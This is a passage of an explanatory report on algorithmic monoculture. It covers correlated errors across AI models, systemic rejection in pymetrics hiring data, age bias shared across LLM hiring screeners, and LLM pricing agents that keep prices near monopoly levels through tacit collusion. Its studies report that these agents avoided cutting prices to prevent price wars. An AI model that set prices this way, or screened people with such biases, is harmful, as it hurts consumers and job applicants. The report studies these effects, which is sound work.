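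Shared components have the clearest link to shared errors. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of them based on a language model closely related to the other, agreed on 97% of their common errors. The 7.6-point effect of a common architecture is further evidence of this link, and Chen also found higher error correlations within model families than between them. But known shared components leave much of the correlation unexplained. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than two from different companies (0.44 against 0.39). The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60.

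The last cause is a shared source that systems consult while in use. If a company register wrongly lists a firm as bankrupt, every lending assistant that consults it may turn the firm down, however differently the assistants were built. Each provider's log would show that its system read the register correctly. Standard benchmarks are little help in measuring this because they usually give each model self-contained questions. The nearest evidence concerns a single model. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, detected no pattern in which questions a model got wrong together when each answer was drawn independently, but did detect one when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Shared text can therefore make errors correlate, but whether it does so across providers has not been measured. This cause may be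 the easiest to remove, because correcting the register would remove the error for every system that reads it.

### Are some cases simply hard?

The objection that some cases are harder than others could apply to all these results. The DIGIT figure, for instance, would be the same if about 12% of the recordings were too garbled for any service to get right and the three services erred independently on the rest.

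Toups and colleagues kept independence as their baseline all the same, but they also tested the objection in several ways.

For one set of faces, ten people had labelled the emotion in each picture. All three services failed more often on pictures the labellers disagreed about. But shared failures exceeded the baseline at every level of disagreement, even for pictures where all ten people agreed.

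They also compared two skin-cancer models with two dermatologists on 656 images whose diagnoses had been confirmed by biopsy. When both dermatologists were right, the models failed together no more often than chance would predict. When both were wrong, the models failed together more often than expected, which supports the objection. Oddly, they also succeeded together more often than expected on those images. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models', so shared error is not unique to machines. But only the models' overlap differed by race. Their rate of joint failure was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline on the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it on the lightest.

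Finally, Toups and colleagues worked out how much harder the hard cases would need to be to fit the data on the nine services. Roughly a quarter of cases would need about 3.5 times the usual failure rate. They call such values quite extreme, though the values don't seem absurd for noisy speech and ambiguous faces.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, press the objection further, using the data from Kim and colleagues, whose study Garg co-wrote. They borrowed a formula from exam scoring:

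chance that model j answers question i correctly = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Once the formula allowed questions to differ in difficulty, most of the excess correlations between models shrank, and some turned slightly negative.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the formula estimates how hard each question is from the same models' answers. If every model is weak on tax law, tax questions will look hard and the shared weakness will disappear from the results. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which then seemed uncorrelated. The correlation appeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors. On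 the HELM data, they could not tell which explanation was right. The Hugging Face models were more varied and fell into clusters that matched their makers rather than the subjects they were good at, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the shared error there is real.

Kohli measured difficulty without using the models, by how much the 100 human labellers disagreed. This disagreement explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved, or 13.5% with a finer scale. Even for pairs on which at least 80% of the labellers agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent voters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead sets the baseline for each pair of models from how the remaining models answered the same questions. It reports that estimates of how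 differently two models were made still help to predict their shared failures.

Difficult inputs probably explain some of the shared mistakes, but not all of them. How many they explain matters for the remedy, because a new provider with its own data might help with a gap in everyone else's training data but can't help with a garbled recording.

### What extra models cannot fix

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask how far several providers that train on the same data can avoid failing the same person by training different models. Their mathematical analysis covers yes-or-no predictions and separates bad luck in who ends up in the data from bad luck in the random choices a training program makes.

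More models don't help with the first kind. Suppose one qualified applicant in a thousand has an unusual background, and a dataset of 1,000 people is otherwise large enough to train an accurate model. The chance that it contains nobody with that background is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. The data then contain no evidence that such applicants are qualified, and every model trained on them may reject them all while scoring well on everyone else. Cutting the chance to 1% takes about 4,600 people, and cutting it to 0.1% takes about 6,900, however many models are trained on the data.

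Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, for some learning problems, reducing the chance of joint failure for some person to γ requires a dataset larger by a factor that grows with log(1/γ), whatever the training method. This is a worst case, and many real blind spots may be easier to remove.

The second kind of bad luck is more tractable, because a fresh run makes new random choices. Suppose a single run has a chance q of failing a certain person, with q below one half. Suppose also that the training method is stable: with the same random choices, two datasets drawn from the same population lead to the same prediction for that person with probability at least 1 − ρ. Then, for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, the chance that k runs all fail the person is at most

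(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 10% and ρ = 1%, the chance that all five runs fail is at most 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, for at least 90% of datasets. Stability produces variety because it makes failure depend mainly on the random choices, which differ between runs.

Such stability takes a lot of data, so unless it is needed for other reasons, Cohen and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of training each model on separate data. If five models trained on independent datasets each have a 10% chance of failing a person, the chance that all five fail that person is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, but this requires five full-sized datasets. If the total amount of data is fixed and a perfect rule exists to be learned, splitting the data in half and training two models can still give a better guarantee against joint failure than training one model on all the data and using it twice.

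A single company could follow this advice when it builds screening tools for several employers. But competing providers would have to agree on which data each would train on, and each would probably end up with a less accurate product.

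## People rejected by every system: the evidence from hiring

Most measurements of shared errors come from test questions, where a model's mistakes don't harm anyone. Hiring is the main exception. Bommasani and colleagues obtained four years of records from pymetrics, the vendor that scores applicants on how they play computer games, and tracked real applicants across employers. The study covers a single vendor, so it shows what happens when many employers buy from the same company. The evidence on models from different providers comes from experiments with invented applicants.

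### One vendor, 156 employers

The records run from December 2018 to December 2022. They contain 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, about half of which had annual revenues above $5 billion.

An applicant plays 12 or 16 short games that measure things like processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job from those of random people in its database. The model scores each new applicant between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend".

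Bommasani and colleagues treat applicants the model didn't recommend as rejected. That seems reasonable, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and a recruiter would probably never look at those applicants. But nobody outside the employers knows how they used the recommendations. In a study of hiring with fewer applicants, people the software ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

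The process makes repeated rejection likely because the vendor stores each person's game results and reuses them for any other application within 330 days. One poor performance can therefore affect every application in that period. The study also found 42 models that each screened applicants for more than one employer. Anyone who applied to two employers using the same model would get the same score from both, but few people did, so most of the repeated rejections must have come from different models that scored the same game results in similar ways.

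Most people (84%) applied to only one position. The models rejected 10% of the people who applied to four positions every time, and 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% is about 21 people.

If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, and the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all four, and 0.02% of those who applied to ten would be rejected by all ten. These figures are rough because some positions are stricter than others. Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, and found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than independence predicts, however many applications they had made.

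They then ran the same comparison on data from an earlier study, in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Assuming independence predicted these results well. It predicted that 57.7% of applicants with two applications would hear from neither company, and the actual figure was 58.2%. For applicants with twenty, it predicted that 0.4% would hear from none, and the actual figure was 0.5%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening.

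This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their résumés to be about equally attractive, which left the companies little to agree on. Real applicants differ a great deal, and employers with no software in common would still tend to reject the same weak ones. The pymetrics records contain no separate measure of applicant quality, so they show that rejections fell on the same people more often than chance would predict, but not how much of this came from sharing a vendor.

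### Would other applications have helped?

To check whether the people who failed everywhere they applied might have applied for the wrong jobs, Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run a random sample of 1,000 applicants through 495 models. They got usable results for 939 applicants, each of whom received recommendations from at least 52 models (11%).

But nobody applies for 495 jobs. If that least successful applicant had applied through 25 of the models, chosen at random, they would still have had about a 6% chance of being rejected by all 25.

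For a more realistic test, the researchers limited each applicant to jobs that similar people had applied for. If Ana applied through model 1, and other applicants to model 1 had also applied through models 2 and 3, her set would be models 1, 2 and 3. The average set contained 145 models, while the average person in the sample had actually applied through 1.23. The researchers drew random applications from these sets and measured the share of people who were rejected every time. It took 25 applications to bring that share below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the models' decisions were independent. Even a recommended application has only reached a recruiter.

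### How pooled figures hide harm to a group

US regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to decide which hiring procedures to examine more closely. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A result below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant.

Across all applications, the pymetrics models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The vendor's researchers had earlier published a similar analysis and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

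But the overall ratio can pass even when the ratio for an individual job fails. Suppose two jobs each attract 100 Black and 100 White applicants. The model for the first job recommends 40 Black and 60 White applicants, a ratio of 0.67. The model for the second recommends 70 of each. Together they recommend 110 of 200 Black applicants and 130 of 200 White applicants, a ratio of 0.85.

Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They found adverse impact on Black applicants at 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants at 5.3%. Of the Black applicants, 30.7% had applied to at least one position that showed adverse impact on their group. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants as often as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. For Asian applicants,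 the number is 29,320.

These figures include a correction for testing hundreds of positions, which will produce some false alarms. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would show adverse impact on Black applicants.

Grouping the positions by occupation mostly doesn't reveal the adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematics, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the limit for adverse impact, although one position in six showed it. These disparities occurred even though the vendor tries to remove them from every model it builds and the games contain no names or other obvious clues to race. Adverse impact doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, but it can be enough to start an investigation.

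One vendor's database held all the data needed for these findings, so the vendor could have counted the people its models rejected every time and tested each position for adverse impact. If the same applications had gone through ten vendors, each could still have tested its own positions. But none could have known that an applicant it rejected had been rejected nine other times, or how many Black applicants had applied to a position with adverse impact somewhere in the market.

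### Ten providers' models and the same candidates

No one has published comparable records from several vendors, so the evidence across providers is experimental. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested open models from ten providers, including Google, Alibaba, Mistral and Nvidia, each before and after post-training.

Each prompt described a vacancy and two candidates and asked the model which candidate to interview. The researchers generated 760 such prompts across 76 occupations, drawing job titles, degrees and skills from real labour-market data. They made eight versions of each prompt by changing one candidate's name, to suggest race and gender, and graduation year, to suggest age. Every model answered every version 20 times, half of them with the candidates in reverse order.

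A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. This is close to systemic failure, except that one model may still choose the candidate half the time or more. Since every choice is between two candidates, models choosing at random would exclude about 0.2% of candidates, and models that always agreed on which candidate to choose would exclude about half.

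The base models excluded 5.6% and the post-trained models 17.3%. This is evidence that post-training makes rival companies' models more likely to give the same answers, and it is more direct than the evidence from earlier work.

Much of the new agreement is probably about who is better qualified. Candidates' fit for the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% after post-training. Some base models' choices, such as those of IBM's, barely depended on qualifications, so part of the increase comes from models that began to do the task properly only after post-training.

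Another part is shared bias, mainly against older candidates. Post-trained models chose candidates aged 45 to 58 about 5.7 percentage points less often than those aged 22 to 35, compared with a gap of 2.1 points for base models. Post-training lowered the older candidates' chances in eight of the ten models. It had no consistent effect for race or gender, and the models tended to favour Black and female candidates slightly.

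After post-training, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight demographic groups. It averaged 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones, so older candidates were 39% more likely to lose with nearly every model. An audit of one model would show a smaller disparity. If a model picks each candidate about half the time, a 5.7-point gap in selection rates means that an older candidate is about 12% more likely to lose any one comparison. Each provider could find that 12% difference in its own model, but finding the 39% difference requires comparing all ten models.

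Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training makes inequality between groups worse, but this depends on how inequality is measured. The gap in exclusion rates between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 percentage points in the base models to 9.5 after post-training. The ratio of the two rates, however, fell from almost three (8.3% against 2.9%) to less than two.

The experiment described each candidate in a few lines of text, not a full résumé. The models had 14 to 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics processor, and many commercial products use larger ones. All ten models received the same instructions, whereas real vendors write their own. When the researchers instead asked the models to rate one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion ranged from 0.4% to 0.9% across groups for base models and from 47% to 55% for post-trained ones. Post-training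 increased both exclusion and bias against older candidates with either question. But changing the question can move the exclusion rate from 17% to about 50%, so the experiment does not provide an estimate of how many people a real job market excludes.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Employers can also be worse off when they share an algorithm, even one that is more accurate than their own judgement. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm available to both.

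In an example with invented numbers, there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm does better, ranking that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates. The outstanding candidate is one of them 85% of the time.

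If each firm uses its own evaluator, the firm that chooses first hires the outstanding candidate 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, it hires an ordinary candidate, and the second firm chooses independently between the two who remain. The second firm's evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time and second 20% of the time. In half of the cases where the outstanding candidate is ranked second, the first firm has already hired the person ranked first, so the second firm hires the outstanding candidate. The second firm therefore succeeds 70% of the time, and the chance that one of the two firms hires the outstanding candidate is 60% + (40% × 70%) = 88%.

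The firms would therefore do better overall if both used their less accurate evaluators, but neither has a reason to keep its own. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%. Neither would find anything wrong by testing the algorithm, because it does outperform the firm's own evaluator. The best combined result, 91%, comes when only one firm uses the algorithm.

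Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must be better, on average, than the second candidate in the same ranking. Second, the firm that picks later must do better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate.

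Some standard mathematical models of ranking errors always meet these conditions, and others don't. In the well-known Plackett–Luce model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference beyond its accuracy. The losses in the published examples are also small, with hiring quality falling by about 4% in a case with three candidates and by about 0.2% in a case with three firms and four candidates. If the algorithm is much better than the evaluators, the firms do better when both use it than when neither does. In the invented case above, that happens when the algorithm ranks the outstanding candidate first more than 76% of the time, and second or third equally often otherwise.

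The effect can be much larger with many firms. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a market in which each applicant has a true value, but firms see only that value plus a random error. The firms either share one score for each applicant or each make their own. With a shared score, applicants get a job if that score is above the cutoff. With separate scores, they get a job if at least one of their scores is above it.

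When many firms score applicants separately, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, even if each firm judges badly. A strong applicant gets many chances at a high score, and a weak one is rarely lucky enough to match it. When the firms share a score, one unlucky error shuts a strong applicant out at every firm.

This result holds only if very large errors are rare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* summarises later work by the same researchers, which finds the reverse when such errors are common enough. Separate scores then end up no better than a lottery, because the highest score goes to whoever had the biggest error.

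A shared score also has benefits for applicants. Everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm, because a score that is good enough for one firm is good enough for all of them. Kim and colleagues' simulated job market showed a similar pattern. Separate scores, by contrast, favour people who send many applications, who are often already better off. Peng and Garg cite US college admissions data in which applicants who submitted 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

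### Do more people go without a job?

Hedden and Raghavan's point that a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of people without one, shared algorithm or not, is the centre of their reply to critics of monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. It holds in the matching model too. (Raghavan also co-wrote the theorem about two firms.)

In one example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, and Firm 1 chooses first. Nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely.

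If the firms share an algorithm, it can rank the candidates in six ways. C comes last in two of them and goes without a job, so C's chance of exclusion is 2/6, or one third.

If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C goes without a job if Firm 1 ranks A first (two rankings) and Firm 2 ranks B above C (three rankings), which makes six pairs. Swapping A and B gives another six. C's chance of going without a job is therefore 12/36, which is again one third.

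This differs from the ten-candidate example of the failure matrix, where overlap decided how many people were rejected by every firm, because screening tools often have a fixed pass mark, while a firm with a fixed number of jobs has to adjust its standard. Suppose ten firms together have jobs for half of a large pool of equally good applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the firms share a score, they can all accept the same top-scoring half. If they score applicants independently and each still accepts half, nearly everyone will get an offer and there won't be enough jobs. For only half of the applicants to get an offer, each firm would have to accept about 6.7% of them.

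So the 4% figure at pymetrics is weak evidence of how many people ended up unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan seem right about this, as long as the number of jobs filled is about the same in both cases. They note that it might differ if firms all pursue the same few candidates and fail to fill their posts.

A shared score can still change who goes without a job. The example with A, B and C treats every ranking as random, but real rankings contain some information about the candidates. In Peng and Garg's model, a shared score excludes more of the applicants whom the firms would have hired if they had known everyone's true value.

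Hedden and Raghavan argue that sharing one algorithm could make it either more or less likely that a whole group is excluded. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, sharing one would be certain to exclude a whole group, while using several might not. If no algorithm did that, a shared one could never exclude a whole group, but separate ones still could, because a person whom every firm ranks second may get no offer. The age bias that Bone and colleagues found suggests that when most models are biased in the same direction, switching to a different provider doesn't remove the bias.

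It also matters whether the same people go without work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture makes this more likely, because any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent job performance. But pymetrics scored applicants on games and kept their results fixed for 330 days, whatever they had learned or done in the meantime. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that long unemployment itself makes employers less likely to offer an interview. So even if the number of unemployed people stays the same, the harm may be greater when the same people are always among them.

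### Does it matter whether anyone considers the application?

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who also worked on the pymetrics study, points out in *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion* (2025) that human mistakes vary from one recruiter to the next. A person who keeps meeting the same model, however, may be wrongly rejected again and again. An applicant with an unusual career path might lose one job because a recruiter dislikes it, but could lose most of the jobs in a field if a widely used model penalises it.

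In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel argues that an applicant has a chance at a job only if the algorithm's score guarantees that a human will consider them. Even if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people considered can vary. If ten firms each pass 100 applications to recruiters, a shared algorithm might choose the same 100 people every time, while separate algorithms could choose as many as 1,000 different people.

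The moral part of the argument draws on contractualism, the view that an arrangement is wrong if someone affected by it could reasonably reject it. Creel holds that the people whom every screen excludes could reasonably reject monoculture if an alternative would exclude fewer people, not just different ones, without burdening firms much. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

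Hedden and Raghavan reply that a rejected applicant still had a chance while preparing the application, just as a team that misses the playoffs had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They also argue that human consideration does little for someone who doesn't get the job, particularly if the person never learns they were considered. They concede that an interview can give an applicant practice and confidence, and that some people may value being considered for its own sake.

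The comparison with sport is only partly convincing, because a team plays many matches before the playoffs, while a pymetrics applicant had one session of games that counted for eleven months. Still, Hedden and Raghavan have a point that human consideration matters mostly because it sometimes leads to a job. So the dispute is partly factual. Creel's worry is serious if recruiters would hire many of the people the algorithm screens out, but if they would hire almost none, the extra attention would do little good. The pymetrics records can't settle this because they end before the employers' decisions.

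### What firms fail to learn

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that monoculture wastes information. They accept that several independent judgements can be better than one, as the two-firm theorem and the matching model show. But they doubt that separate algorithms are independent, and the tests of language models from different companies support that doubt. Firms gain less from using different models when the models' errors overlap more.

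The version they find perhaps most compelling concerns learning. A firm finds out how well a type of person does a job only by hiring some of them. Suppose the first few graduates of a new training course happen to do badly. A shared algorithm then marks down everyone from that course, so no firm hires them and no firm gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. If five firms used separate algorithms, each with a 20% chance of such an unlucky start, all five would make the mistake only 0.03% of the time.

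Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for people who repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one that has done better so far. Given enough time, the group as a whole is more likely to be wrong about which option is better if everyone shares all their results than if they split into separate groups that learn on their own.

Hiring is a little different because two firms can't employ the same person. A firm that loses its first choice to another firm must try someone else, so it learns something new. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring to test whether this learning makes up for firms starting with the same information. Firms that started with separate information still hired better people over time and misjudged fewer candidates at the end.

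One proposed answer to the objection is a single algorithm that combines what all the separate ones know. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that used the average of all the firms' scores made the best hires. Firms that each used their own score did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary score did worse. In the repeated hiring simulation, firms also made much better hires when they pooled their initial information than when they kept it separate.

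They acknowledge that this may not be practical. Someone would have to collect and combine every firm's evaluations, which could cost more than it was worth, and competing vendors would have little reason to share theirs. A combined algorithm would still give an applicant the same score everywhere, so any mistake that remained after averaging would affect every application.

### What each side would have researchers measure

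If Creel is right, the main measure should be the share of applicants who fail every first screen, compared with the share expected if the screens' decisions were independent and the number of applications were the same. Harm to groups should be checked separately for each position, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend. They note that New York City's guidance on auditing hiring algorithms appears to merge data from different employers, which could hide the kind of disparity they found. Counting the people who fail every screen is harder because it requires linking each person's results across employers.

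Hedden and Raghavan hold that screening results matter only if they change who gets work. Researchers would therefore need to know who gets hired, how long the others stay unemployed and whether the same people miss out each year. Hedden and Raghavan call for studies of natural experiments, which could include many employers adopting or dropping the same vendor at about the same time.

Detecting the harm described by the theorem about two firms requires measuring the quality of the people hired across a whole market. A firm that compares the shared algorithm with its own evaluator will get a result that favours the algorithm, even when all the firms would do better without it.

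A fairly cheap trial would help answer several of these questions. Employers could send recruiters a small random sample of the applicants their algorithms rejected, without telling the recruiters which ones they are, then record who gets hired and how well they do. This would show how often the algorithms reject people worth hiring. It would also give some rejected applicants the human consideration that Creel wants for them, and give employers evidence about the kinds of applicant their algorithms have stopped choosing.

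## Pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement

Unlike screening tools, pricing agents react to each other's past prices. This can lead to tacit collusion, where prices stay high without an agreement, even when the agents come from providers that have never been in contact.

Nearly all the evidence on AI agents comes from simulated markets. The best evidence from a real market concerns an earlier generation of pricing software used by German petrol stations.

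### Why cutting the price stops paying

Most of the simulations use the same small market. Two sellers offer similar products, each with a quality of 2 and a cost of $1. In every round both sellers set a price at the same moment, and customers buy from one of them or not at all. Out of 100 customers, the number who buy from seller A is

100 × e^((2 − a)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − a)/0.25) + e^((2 − b)/0.25) + 1]

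where a and b are the two sellers' prices. The 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 sets the price sensitivity, and a smaller number would mean that more customers switch for a small saving.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) derives two benchmarks, a competitive price of about $1.47 and a monopoly price of about $1.92. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both products would charge. If s is the share of customers who buy from each seller, the competitive price satisfies p = 1 + 0.25 ÷ (1 − s) and the monopoly price satisfies p = 1 + 0.25 ÷ (1 − 2s). The monopoly formula has 2s because a customer who switches from one product to the other still buys from the same owner.

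The table shows an invented case in which both sellers charge $1.70 and A tries to undercut B, but the amounts follow from the formula.

| Round | A's price | B's price | A's units | A's profit | B's units | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.70 | $1.70 | 43.5 | $30.42 | 43.5 | $30.42 |
| 2 | $1.60 | $1.70 | 53.4 | $32.05 | 35.8 | $25.06 |
| 3 | $1.60 | $1.60 | 45.4 | $27.25 | 45.4 | $27.25 |
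| 4 | $1.70 | $1.60 | 35.8 | $25.06 | 53.4 | $32.05 |
| 5 | $1.70 | $1.70 | 43.5 | $30.42 | 43.5 | $30.42 |

A's cut earns it an extra $1.63 in round 2. Then B matches the cut, and A earns $3.17 less than it did at the start. In round 4, A goes back to $1.70 and loses customers until B follows. The whole attempt costs A $6.90. An agent that has experienced this a few times, or that predicts it, stops cutting, and so does its rival. The price stays at $1.70, even though either seller could earn more by cutting if the other didn't change its price.

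How well this works depends on how much a seller cares about later profits. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the condition for a simple model in which the rival answers any cut by charging the competitive price forever. Holding the high price pays if

δ ≥ (profit from cutting − profit from holding) ÷ (profit from cutting − competitive profit)

where δ is what a dollar earned in the next round is worth now. In the standard market, A's most profitable cut from $1.70 is to about $1.57. It earns $32.14, so δ must be at least (32.14 − 30.42) ÷ (32.14 − 22.29), or about 0.17. At the monopoly price the threshold is about 0.39, because there is more to gain from a cut. It also rises if cuts can go unnoticed. If B detected only one cut in ten, the threshold at $1.70 would be about 0.68.

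A shop that changes its prices daily values a dollar tomorrow almost as much as a dollar today, so in theory both high and low prices are easy to sustain. Experiments are needed to find out which prices a real algorithm will reach, because the theory shows only which prices can last, as Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*.

### The collusion score

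To compare experiments, researchers usually convert profits into a score:

collusion score = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means sellers earn what they would under competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist would. In the standard market, the competitive profit is $22.29 per seller and the monopoly profit is $33.75. If both sellers charge $1.70, each earns $30.42, and the score is (30.42 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29), or about 0.71.

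Some studies, including Garra's, use prices instead of profits in the formula. The same two sellers then score only about 0.50, because their price is halfway to the monopoly level. Their score based on profits is higher because the first half of the price increase brings most of the extra profit.

A negative profit score can mean either that prices are very low or that they are so high that they hurt the sellers' own profits. If both sellers charged $2.60, for example, most customers would buy nothing, and the score would be about −0.87.

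### What the two logs would contain

If A and B both charge $1.70, each agent's log for that round would show both prices, 43.5 units sold and a profit of $30.42. If the agents are language models, the logs would also contain text. The agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiments had to write a rationale for every price and a plan for later rounds, so an agent might typically write that $1.70 has been profitable and that a cut could start a price war.

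Neither log contains the $22.29 that the sellers would earn under competition, and without it nobody can calculate the score. The sellers don't know the demand formula and may never have charged $1.47. Combining the logs would help less than it does in hiring, because each log already contains the rival's prices. Someone with both logs could estimate demand more accurately, but would still have to work out what prices and profits would have been under competition.

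The audit by Hartline and colleagues checks for profit that a seller passed up, and it would find little here. A could gain only $1.72 a round, less than 6% of its profit, by charging $1.57 while B stays at $1.70.

### Learning algorithms and German petrol stations

The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues started much of this research in 2020 with an experiment on Q-learning, an older kind of learning algorithm. A Q-learning seller keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every price it could charge, given the prices both sellers charged last time. After each round it updates one entry:

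new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value available next round)

The parameter α controls how fast the pricing algorithm learns. The algorithm usually picks the price with the highest estimated value, and sometimes a random one. It starts with no information about competition, but when two such algorithms competed, they ended up charging more than the competitive price. They also learned to respond to price cuts. When one seller cut its price, the other cut its own, and over several rounds both returned to the high price.

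Other researchers doubted this would matter in practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, mention the long and costly training and the risk that competitors will exploit the algorithm. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the training, they stopped after a billion rounds or once the preferred prices had not changed for 100,000 rounds, whichever came first. At one price change an hour, 100,000 rounds would take more than eleven years.

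Researchers also dispute whether the algorithms were really coordinating. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites studies in which similar prices arise simply because the algorithms explore too little. Bichler and colleagues tested seven other standard algorithms in a more competitive market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After 10 million rounds, prices were at or near the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm. When both sellers used UCB, prices stayed close to the highest that customers would pay. Learning algorithms can therefore produce high prices, but they did not typically do so in that market.

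The German study is valuable because its customers were real. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. No public list showed which stations had bought it, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in a station's pricing, such as how often it changed its prices and how quickly it responded to a rival. According to Lee's summary, margins rose where both stations in a local pair had adopted the software, but not where only one had.

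This pattern is what one would expect if the harm came from two algorithms reacting to each other. A vendor that supplied one of the stations would have seen its customer's margin rise after the rival adopted an algorithm, with no change in its own software to explain it. But the study infers adoption from pricing habits, and that inference will sometimes be wrong. Prices alone also don't show whether two neighbouring stations used the same vendor, so the study isn't clear evidence of a cross-provider failure.

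Other field evidence is less specific. Lee cites a study of Amazon sellers whose repricing patterns were consistent with tacit collusion, and Fish and colleagues cite one that found markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But firms that adopt such tools may also differ from other firms in other ways.

### Language models need no training period

Fish and colleagues put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the standard market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw up to 100 earlier rounds and the notes it had left for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion, how demand worked or that the rival was a machine.

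The experiment compared two versions of the instructions that differed in only a few lines, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit was the goal and warned against actions that would undermine it. The other encouraged experiments and noted that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about competition law.

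To find out why the agents avoided cutting prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence from another run about avoiding price wars. The agent then set a higher price than it had originally, so concern about price wars is at least part of the cause. Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold with the newer GPT-5.2.

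The size of the effect depends on the model. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between the instructions, but lower prices. With the profit-focused version, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the other version, only 29% ended above the competitive price.

Companies have begun to use such systems. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Keppo and colleagues say that these uses are too recent to have produced enough public data, so nobody has yet studied pricing by language models in the way Assad and colleagues studied petrol pricing.

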